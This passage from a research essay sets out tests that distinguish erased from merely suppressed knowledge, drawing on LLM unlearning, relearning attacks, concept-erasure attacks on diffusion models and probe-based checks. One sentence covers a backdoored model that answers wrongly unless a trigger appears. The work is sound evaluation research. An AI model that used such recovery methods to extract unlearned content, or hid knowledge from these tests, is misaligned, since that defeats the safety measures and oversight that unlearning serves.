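A model without the knowledge can still guess, so its recovery rate would be above zero. Deeb and Roger gave the same training on T to a Llama model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, as seems likely, that accuracy corresponds to a recovery rate of a little over 31%. A rate below 35% is therefore close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get.

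Some of the 88% recovery also comes from guessing. If the original model gets 70% of V right and guessing gets 25%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original. That is still strong evidence against erasure. The remaining doubt is whether the facts are independent, since a model might work out the year of a real event from related events that it was never asked to forget. Invented birthdays avoid this problem, but two of the three methods gave the opposite result on them.

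Other studies trained unlearned models on text even further from the forgotten facts. In *BLUR* (2025), training on Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text, slightly raised the overlap between the unlearned model's answers and those it gave before unlearning. Lorem Ipsum cannot teach the facts, but the overlap score counts shared words, so a model may score higher by writing normal sentences again, without recalling anything.

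*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that, for all three unlearning methods tested, training on text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material brought back more of that material than training on text about the same subject. This would make sense if unlearning had suppressed a kind of sentence along with the facts in it. Repeating the training on a model that never had the facts would show how much of the gain comes from learning the sentence pattern.

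Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the information had survived. They froze the second half of Llama's layers and trained the first half on the birthdays until the model got 98% right. They then froze the first half and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the weights trained on the birthdays stayed the same.

Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays the model was meant to forget and was 82% on those it was meant to keep. Training on some of the birthdays it was meant to forget brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The test can therefore detect knowledge that later layers hide, even when they hide only some people's birthdays. Deeb and Roger warn that it might fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network.

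### A usable score below the threshold

*Hidden not Deleted* studies a network small enough that experimenters can trace every contribution to an output. The input, x, has 16 features, each present 10% of the time. The network compresses them into a hidden state of four numbers, h = Ex, and rebuilds the input as ReLU(Uh + b). In the main experiments, two features, A and B, push the hidden state in exactly opposite directions.

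The experimenters froze E, trained the network to rebuild all the features, and then trained it to keep the output for B small. Since E never changed, every input produced the same hidden state before and after suppression. Any failure to output B must therefore come from U, b or the ReLU.

Suppose B alone adds 0.5 to B's score, A alone subtracts 0.5, and training has lowered B's bias to −0.6. The score is then −0.1 when only B is present and −1.1 when only A is present. It is still higher for B, but the ReLU turns both negative values into zero. Raising the bias to zero changes the scores to 0.5 and −0.5, so the output is positive for B and zero for A.

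The paper measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input with B gets a higher output than a random input without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 100 networks, AUROC was 0.505 after suppression, and restoring B's bias to its pre-suppression value raised it to 0.815. With a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output caught only 35.5% of the inputs with B.

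A larger output is not enough to show recovery. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value turns the scores of −0.1 and −1.1 into 0.1 and 1.1, so the output is largest when B is absent. In the trained networks, this change gave an AUROC of 0.159. A test using only inputs with B would have counted the larger output as a success. As with Rupa and Andy's reversed probe, a score this far below chance also means that information about B was present.

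Restoring the bias worked much less well in other versions of the network. The table gives the average AUROC for 30 networks of each kind.

| Network | Before suppression | After suppression | Bias restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, opposite directions imposed | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| One layer, directions learned in training | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 |
| Extra trainable layer | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
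| GELU in place of ReLU | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

With an extra layer, suppression also changed the state that reached the readout. Restoring B's readout weights along with the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.688. With GELU, a smoother function that doesn't turn all negative scores into zero, suppression shrank the output for B to about a twentieth of its size but barely changed the ranking, so restoring the bias had nothing to recover.

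Restoring the bias also failed when training could change E. The length of B's contribution to the hidden state shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501. A linear probe on the hidden state did little better, at 0.511, but a probe made of decision trees still reached 0.722. Adding a little noise to the hidden state lowered the tree probe's score to 0.502. Before suppression, it scored 0.931 without noise and 0.915 with it. The verdict therefore also depends on whether the probes are given exact hidden states.

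These networks also lose some information that no reader can recover. Because A and B push in opposite directions, the hidden state h depends only on the difference between their strengths. If the other features are equal, an input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same h as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. The two inputs are therefore indistinguishable at h even before suppression begins.

### An analysis dropped from the beam

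Some parsers keep an explicit list of possible readings as they process a sentence, so an experimenter can see which readings they have lost. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) used neural networks that predict both the next word and the next step in building a grammatical analysis. After each word, a beam search keeps the k most probable partial analyses and drops the rest.

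"When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm" has the same ambiguity as the sentence about the band and the party, and "remained" rules out the usual reading, in which the girl attacked the lamb. A parser that has dropped the correct analysis cannot bring it back, because it builds new analyses only by extending those on its list. A parser that has kept it with a low probability can still use it, since the probability of the next word is a weighted average over the list:

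p(next word) = Σ_s p(next word | s) p(s)

Here s is one of the kept analyses and p(s) is its share of their total probability. Suppose the correct analysis has a share of 2% and gives "remained" a probability of 0.1, while the other analyses give it 0.0001. The weighted average is about 0.0021, so the surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, is 8.9 bits. If the parser has dropped the correct analysis, the probability is 0.0001 and the surprisal is 13.3 bits.

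Timkey and colleagues tested twelve beam widths from 1 to 1,000. They compared each sentence with an unambiguous version, which in this example has a comma after "attacked", and measured how much more surprising "remained" and the next two words were in the ambiguous one. This garden-path effect was generally largest at widths between 2 and 10, then shrank to a steady level as the beam widened. Narrower beams also gave the correct reading a smaller share of the probability before the ambiguity ended, which would be expected if they dropped that reading more often.

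However, the effect was smallest at a width of 1. The single analysis was usually so poor that "remained" was about equally surprising with and without the comma. A small difference in surprisal can therefore occur whether a parser has lost the correct reading or kept it.

Even a wide beam can lose a reading, because many analyses differ only in details unrelated to the ambiguity. A list of 1,000 analyses often contained none with the correct reading. Timkey and colleagues therefore controlled whether the correct reading was present. In one condition, they removed every analysis with that reading from a list of 1,000. In the other, they added correct analyses, which they made by parsing a version of the sentence with an unambiguous verb and then restoring the original verb. The garden-path effect was consistently larger when the correct reading was missing.

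Even when the correct analysis was missing from their list, the parsers did not assign very high surprisal to a word that the remaining analyses made ungrammatical. They predicted a far smaller slowdown in reading than human readers show, whether or not the list contained the correct analysis. A word's surprisal depends on both which analyses the network has kept and how well it handles an ungrammatical continuation.

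### Checking a test on a known case

Researchers can measure how often a test is wrong by trying it on systems whose losses are known. On the small ReLU networks, a test of the output alone would indicate erasure where the hidden state had not changed, and a linear probe would indicate erasure where a tree probe still found a signal. On the parsers, a researcher could check whether a test distinguishes readings the beam has dropped from those it has kept at a low probability.

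Deeb and Roger's birthdays provide two known cases to compare with an unlearned model, one model that never saw the birthdays and one that certainly still held them. If the unlearned model scores close to the one that never saw them, it has passed a test that can detect at least one kind of hiding.

None of these systems has the difficulty in the running example, where the model can rebuild the alternative from the edge list. A test could therefore separate dropped from kept analyses perfectly in a parser and still mistake a rebuilt alternative for a kept one in a transformer. A transformer also has no list of readings to check the test's result against, although Hanna and Mueller found features that respond to each reading of an ambiguous sentence.

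The experimenters defined the ReLU network's single target in advance, and one saved number was enough to expose it. A fact in a large model may depend on many weights in many layers, and someone who receives only the unlearned model has no earlier checkpoint to restore them from.

Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easier to remove than the facts from pretraining because fine-tuning makes shallower changes. If so, a method that works on facts planted by fine-tuning may still fail on facts learned in pretraining.

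## A combined test for erasure and suppression

Different tests of the same model can easily support different conclusions about whether it has lost an alternative or only stopped selecting it. A study of image generators shows how this happens and what a combined test needs to handle such conflicts.

### Four kinds of test on image generators

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* examines seven methods for stopping Stable Diffusion 1.4 from drawing a concept, such as a church or the style of Van Gogh. The aim was to find out which methods steer the model away from the concept (guidance-based avoidance) and which destroy its ability to draw it (destruction-based removal). The researchers used four kinds of test:

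- **Searching for an input.** Textual inversion trains a new word vector on 100 images, and an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk optimises the prompt.
- **Giving visual context.** The erased model fills in the hidden centre of a picture, or finishes an image after the original model has run the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps.
- **Adding noise.** Extra noise after each step makes the process wander more widely, and the researchers keep the best match to the concept out of 24 images.
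- **Tracing the replacement.** The researchers follow what the model draws instead of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the same figure for concepts the model was meant to keep.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
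|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts. RECE does nearly as well as gradient ascent against UnlearnDiffAtk, but textual inversion brings the concept back 58.2% of the time. STEREO resists both searches, yet its score rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model runs 10 steps instead of 5. Task Vector resists textual inversion but still fills in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. In some cases, adding noise brought back a church that neither search had recovered, even in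 models erased with gradient ascent or STEREO.

Tracing gave less direct evidence. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one replacement for the concept, while the two ESD methods produced more varied images. The paper treats a consistent replacement as a sign of removal, but acknowledges that avoidance can also produce one.

Many of the positive results are ambiguous because the tests supply part of the concept they are meant to detect. Textual inversion learns from example images, and an image partly generated by the original model may already contain the outline of a church. A generator trained without images of churches would show how much these aids contribute, but the study did not include one. The inpainting scores are ambiguous for a similar reason. The hidden square covers only about 19% of the picture and the classifier is applied to the whole picture, so even gradient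 ascent scores 61.7%, against 77.7% for the original model.

The negative results are ambiguous too. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the model could draw other concepts only 52% to 53% of the time, against 75% after UCE, so the low scores on the erased concept for those two methods may partly reflect general damage. The paper sensibly recommends a varied set of tests. But such a set also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for what to conclude when the tests disagree, and a trial on cases where the right verdict is known.

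### Prompts that change only the unchosen path

The following proposed design for the graph example combines methods and controls from the studies described so far. It is untested as a whole.

The experimenter first specifies the place, the readers and the period. The place is the hidden state at the newest position, after one chosen layer. The readers are a linear classifier and a small neural network, both of fixed size. The period runs from the last token of the prompt to the first token after the model has chosen a branch. Finding erasure would therefore mean that these readers can no longer recover the alternative from the newest state, though the cached states for the prompt would still be intact.

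The graph also has to change, because in the pair used so far, a single edge reveals the unchosen path. A longer branch avoids this. Node 17 leads to both 13 and 5. One of these connects to node 9 and the other to node 4. Either 9 or 4 connects to the goal, node 2, and the other to a dead end, node 15.

| 13 connects to | Connected to the goal | Unchosen path |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1 17 **13** 9 2 |
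| 9 | 4 | 1 17 **5** 4 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 17 **5** 9 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 17 **13** 4 2 |

The target is whether the path goes through 13 or 5. Two prompts form a matched pair if they differ in only one of the first two columns. The chosen branch has the same shape and stays fixed, so the model writes the same answer, such as "1 11 8 3 2", for all four prompts. The experimenter drops any set of four in which the answer varies.

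No single connection predicts the target, and this limits what a linear probe can do with a state that only lists the connections. Let a be 1 if 13 connects to 9 and −1 if it connects to 4. Let b be 1 if 9 connects to the goal and −1 if 4 does. The path goes through 13 exactly when ab = 1. If the state merely adds one vector for a and another for b, a linear classifier's log-odds for 13 have the form

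s = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b

The average of ab·s over the four prompts is zero. The log loss, log₂(1 + exp(−ab·s)), is a convex function of ab·s, so its average is at least its value at zero, which is 1 bit, the same as guessing. A linear probe whose average loss is below 1 bit must be reading a state that combines the two facts.

Random weights can also combine facts by accident, so the experimenter should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the trained model is evidence that the model computed the path.

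In each prompt, the edges from 17 to 13 and 5 come early, and the edges that vary come last, followed by a fixed closing phrase. This order keeps each candidate's vector the same in all four prompts, as in Sion's late pairs, so elimination cannot reveal the target.

### Measuring before, at and after the choice

The experimenter reads the state at three positions: the last token of the closing phrase (before the choice), the opening "1", where the model selects 11 over 17 (at the choice), and the token 11 (after it).

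The score at each position is usable information in bits, measured on new graphs. A perfect probe scores 1 and a guess scores 0. A well-calibrated probe scores about 0.53 if it is right 90% of the time and about 0.05 if it is right 63% of the time. I would set the threshold at 0.05. A result is "yes" if its whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, "no" if the whole interval lies below it, and "unclear" otherwise. A small experiment with a wide interval therefore cannot produce a "no".

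If the linear probe does not find the alternative before the choice, the test stops, because there is no known information to lose. If the probe does find it, the experimenter applies the same probe unchanged at the later positions and also fits new probes there, in case the information is still present in a different form.

The first control checks that the probes can read a continuation at that position. It uses another set of prompts in which the chosen branch varies in the same way, and the probes have to identify whether node 8 or node 6 follows 11. This task is easier because the model is about to write the answer, so a failure is more informative than a success. *Hidden not Deleted* advises testing inputs that lack the target, so the second control uses graphs in which neither 13 nor 5 leads to the goal. A probe that is just as confident about these graphs is probably detecting something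 other than a complete path.

### Blocking the edge list

If the alternative is readable at token 11, the experimenter still has to determine whether the model retained it or reconstructed it. This requires controlling what information is available at the new position.

This is possible because the state at each new position starts from the token's own embedding, and the token is 11 in every prompt. Any information that distinguishes the prompts must arrive through attention, because the other parts of a layer process each position separately. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about trigger words.

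An attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to chosen others. It sets the attention score for each blocked pair to minus infinity before the softmax, so that pair's weight becomes zero and the remaining weights increase to keep the sum at one. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced the method to find out where models look up facts. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, stopping the last position from attending to the tokens that name the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the model's prediction by up to 60%.

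A knockout that blocks only one position can leave indirect routes open. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked the answer position of a vision-language model from attending to the question, and accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. The tokens between the question and the answer could still attend to the question, and the answer position could attend to those tokens. In the study of trigger words, blocking only the later layers may also not be enough, because an early layer may already have copied the information to another position.

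In the graph test, the block should therefore cover every layer at every position from 11 onwards. It hides all the edge tokens but leaves the closing phrase and the opening "1" visible. The block starts only after the model has read the prompt and made its choice as usual. *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses this kind of block on models that control robots, to stop the positions that produce actions from reading the text or the image.

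If the alternative is still readable at 11 under the block, it must have come from states that the model computed before writing 11, which is retention. If it is readable only without the block, it reached 11 from the edge tokens. The model probably rebuilt the path from the edges, but tokens near the end of the edge list might already hold a finished path. Probing the edge tokens for the path would help to decide between these. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) used knockouts to test for something similar in a model trained on a symbolic reasoning task, where certain earlier positions seemed to carry information that the final position needed.

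Blocking the closing phrase and the opening "1" as well checks the software. Everything the new position can read is then identical across the four prompts, so the score must be zero. A nonzero score means that the block lets some information through.

The block may also damage the model. The main check is to apply the same block to the prompts that vary the chosen branch and test whether the state at 11 still reveals node 8 or 6. If it does, the block has not prevented earlier results from reaching the new position. If it doesn't, either the block damaged the model too much or the model normally looks up each edge as it needs it. In either case, losing the unchosen path under the block means little.

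Another check is to block a similar number of irrelevant routes. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares ten kinds of blocked route in the same layers, because a knockout changes the computation rather than the input. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks the route from an identity to an item associated with it. It then blocks the route from an identity with no such association, where the effect should not appear. In the graph test, the experimenter could add filler lines to the prompt and block those instead of the edges. The experimenter should train all probes for blocked runs on blocked runs, since the block may change how the states encode the path.

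### Swapping the later states

Probes show what an outside reader can recover. To test whether the model itself can use the information, the experimenter lets it finish "1 11 8 3 2", asks for another path and supplies the opening "1 17", which is the same for all four prompts. The experimenter then measures the difference between the model's scores for 13 and 5.

The experimenter then repeats the run but overwrites the states at the answer's tokens, in every layer, with the states from the other run in the matched pair. For example, the path might go through 13 in the recipient's edge list and through 5 in the run that supplied the states. If the model now favours 5, the inserted states carried the alternative in a form that the later computation used. If it still favours 13, it may just have read the edge list again, so this is only weak evidence that the inserted states lacked the alternative.

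The edge list has to stay visible in this step. If only the swapped states were visible, the recipient would repeat the donor's computation, and the result would be no more informative than an ordinary forced continuation of the donor under the same block.

The four prompts provide a good control. The top and bottom rows of the table differ in both connections, but both paths go through 13. Swapping states between these two prompts therefore inserts states from a different graph without changing the target. If the model's preference shifts as much as it does after a swap between matched pairs, the shift comes from the disturbance caused by swapping, not from the donor's path.

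This step needs a model that can give a second path on request. Training a small model to do so would favor keeping the second path, so the result might not apply to a model trained to give only one.

### Calibration on manufactured cases

The experimenter should try the test on cases with a known answer before using it on ordinary runs. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) did this for measures of forgetting used in unlearning research. In *OpenUnlearning*, they trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 without them, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. ROUGE, a common score based on word overlap, ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it only 79% of the time.

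*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* introduced a method for reading which of several options a model recognises as correct, and tested it on models that certainly had the answers. In a model trained to give wrong answers unless a trigger appeared, the method found the hidden answer with an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.30 for questions that the model could not answer. The paper's examples of erasure were unlearned models, and it is less certain that these had lost the answers. A combined test needs both models known to have lost an answer and models known to be suppressing one.

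An experimenter can easily manufacture suppression by subtracting 5 from the logit for 17 at the opening "1" and changing nothing else. In the running example, this cuts the probability of 17 from 0.38 to about 0.004. The hidden state at that position is unchanged, so if the probes could read the alternative there before the change, the correct verdict for that position is suppression.

The experimenter can't conclude anything certain about the token 11 from this case, because the unmodified model might lose the alternative there on its own. To calibrate the test at that position, the experimenter also has to plant a trace by adding a small vector to the state. The vector's sign depends on whether the path goes through 13 or 5, and varying its length shows how weak a trace the probes can detect.

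To manufacture erasure, the experimenter lets the run proceed untouched until the model has chosen 11, then replaces all the cached states that later positions can read with those from a randomly picked member of the matched pair. The new states encode one of the two unchosen paths, but because the pick was random, they are independent of the true one. The true alternative was readable before the choice, but no reader can recover it from anything that follows.

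Real states from the other prompt are better than zeros or averages because the model continues as it would have for that prompt, so the control on the chosen branch should still pass. With zeros, the model might fail at everything, in which case the test should return "undetermined" rather than "erasure".

The test needs a further case because the prompt still lists the edges. In this case, the experimenter replaces only the states at the closing phrase and the opening "1" and leaves the true edge tokens visible. Any information about the true path at the token 11 must then come from the edge tokens, so the test must not report a retained trace in the closing phrase or the opening "1".

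The test has to classify both the suppression and the erasure correctly, at a rate the experimenter fixes in advance, such as 95% of repeated runs. If it gets either wrong, its results on ordinary runs can't be trusted until the test is fixed. The fix may be simple. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* reports that its method first scored 0.389 on Gemma-3, then 0.735 after the hidden states were rescaled to stop a few very large coordinates from dominating the rest. Without a known case to check against, the lower score could have been mistaken for missing knowledge.

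### From results to verdicts

In the table, "yes", "no" and "unclear" are based on the newly fitted probes and the 0.05-bit threshold. The control is the reading of the chosen branch in the same kind of run.

| Before the choice | After it, ordinary run | After it, edge list blocked | Control | Permitted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No or unclear | Any | Any | Any | Undetermined, because the alternative may never have been there |
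| Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes | Suppression, with a retained trace |
| Yes | Yes | No | Passes | Recoverable, but probably rebuilt from the edge list |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fails under the block | Recoverable; retention or reconstruction undetermined |
| Yes | No | No | Passes | Erasure at this place, for these readers |
| Yes | No | No | Fails | Undetermined |
| Yes | No | Yes | Any | Undetermined; check the probes, since a block cannot add information about the path |
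| Yes | Unclear | Any | Any | Undetermined; collect more graphs |

If the result under the block is unclear, it doesn't distinguish retention from reconstruction. A swap can also override a negative probe result. If the probes find nothing after the choice, but the swap makes the model follow the donor's path and the control swap does not, then the answer's states do carry the alternative. The model's later layers can use it even though the probes did not detect it, so the table's classification of erasure no longer holds for the answer's states as a whole.

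I think "undetermined" should be a common result, because only one row of the table allows a claim of erasure. That row requires that the alternative was readable before the choice, that the interval afterwards is narrow and near zero, and that the probe still works.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a model passes the calibration and then produces the following scores, in bits. All of these numbers are invented.

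| Measurement | Unchosen branch, 13 or 5 | Chosen branch, 8 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 0.42 (0.38 to 0.46) | 0.55 |
| At the choice, new probe | 0.40 (0.36 to 0.44) | 0.60 |
| After it, unchanged probe | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0.20 |
| After it, new probe | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.70 |
| After it, edge list blocked, new probe | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) | 0.48 |
| After it, everything earlier blocked | 0.00 | 0.00 |

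The alternative is recoverable, but the model probably rebuilds it from the edge list. A newly fitted probe finds 0.31 bits about the unchosen branch, but when access to the edge list is blocked, almost nothing about that branch reaches the token 11, although the chosen branch still comes through clearly. Without the block, a researcher with only the unchanged probe would probably report, wrongly, that the model loses the alternative as soon as it chooses, and one who fitted a new probe might report, also wrongly, that the model keeps it.

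Suppose also that the model follows the donor's path in 4% of swaps between matched pairs and changes its preference in 3% of the control swaps. This result fits the verdict, because a model that rereads the edge list relies little on the inserted states.

Small changes to the table would change the conclusion. If the blocked score for the unchosen branch were 0.20 (0.16 to 0.24), we would conclude that the branch was suppressed and that the model retained a trace of it. If instead the blocked score for the chosen branch fell to 0.03, the control would fail, and the test could not distinguish retention from reconstruction.

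### Adapting the test to unlearning

For unlearning, the period is a stretch of training. The question does not contain the answer, so blocking the prompt is unnecessary. The test does need the same control that a probe needs, which is a model that never learned the facts. This model also serves as the manufactured case of erasure. To manufacture suppression, the experimenter lowers only the answers' logits in the original model, which leaves the knowledge in place.

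In this test, the matched pair is two models. The experimenter trains one on an invented fact and the other on a different version of it, then applies the same unlearning method to both. If a reader can still tell afterwards which version a model learned, the method did not remove the fact.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, have already built a swap that uses a never-trained model. They insert its hidden states into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions that predict the answer, and measure how far the log probability of the answer falls. Call this drop D₁. They then insert the unlearned model's states and measure the drop D₂. The erasure at that layer is

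D₂ / D₁, limited to the range 0 to 1

A value near 0 means the original model can still recover the answer from the unlearned model's states, and a value near 1 means those states help it as little as the states of a model never trained on the facts. The overall score averages the values from layers where D₁ exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers with larger D₁.

Lee and colleagues checked the score on models with known gaps in their training. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 0.153 when training had left out 10% of the facts, 0.496 when it had left out half, and 1.000 for the model that defines the top of the scale. They also tested the score on groups of models trained with and without the facts, like those of Dorna and colleagues. It ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it 97.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the similarity measure CKA.

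These are strong results, but the test uses the original model's later layers to decode the facts. If unlearning only rewrote the facts in a form that those layers cannot use, the score would also be near 1. The combined test would therefore add newly fitted probes on both the unlearned and the never-trained model. A high swap score would mean that the facts had changed form if the probes also did clearly better on the unlearned model than on the never-trained one.

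For facts learned in pretraining, a model that was never trained on them is seldom available for comparison. Instead, *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) proposes using invented people and places, which no model can have learned about. Questions about them show how often a test detects knowledge that the model cannot have. They do not show how well a model could guess forgotten facts about a real person from other things it learned, so a slightly higher score for real entities than for invented ones would not settle whether the facts were erased or suppressed.
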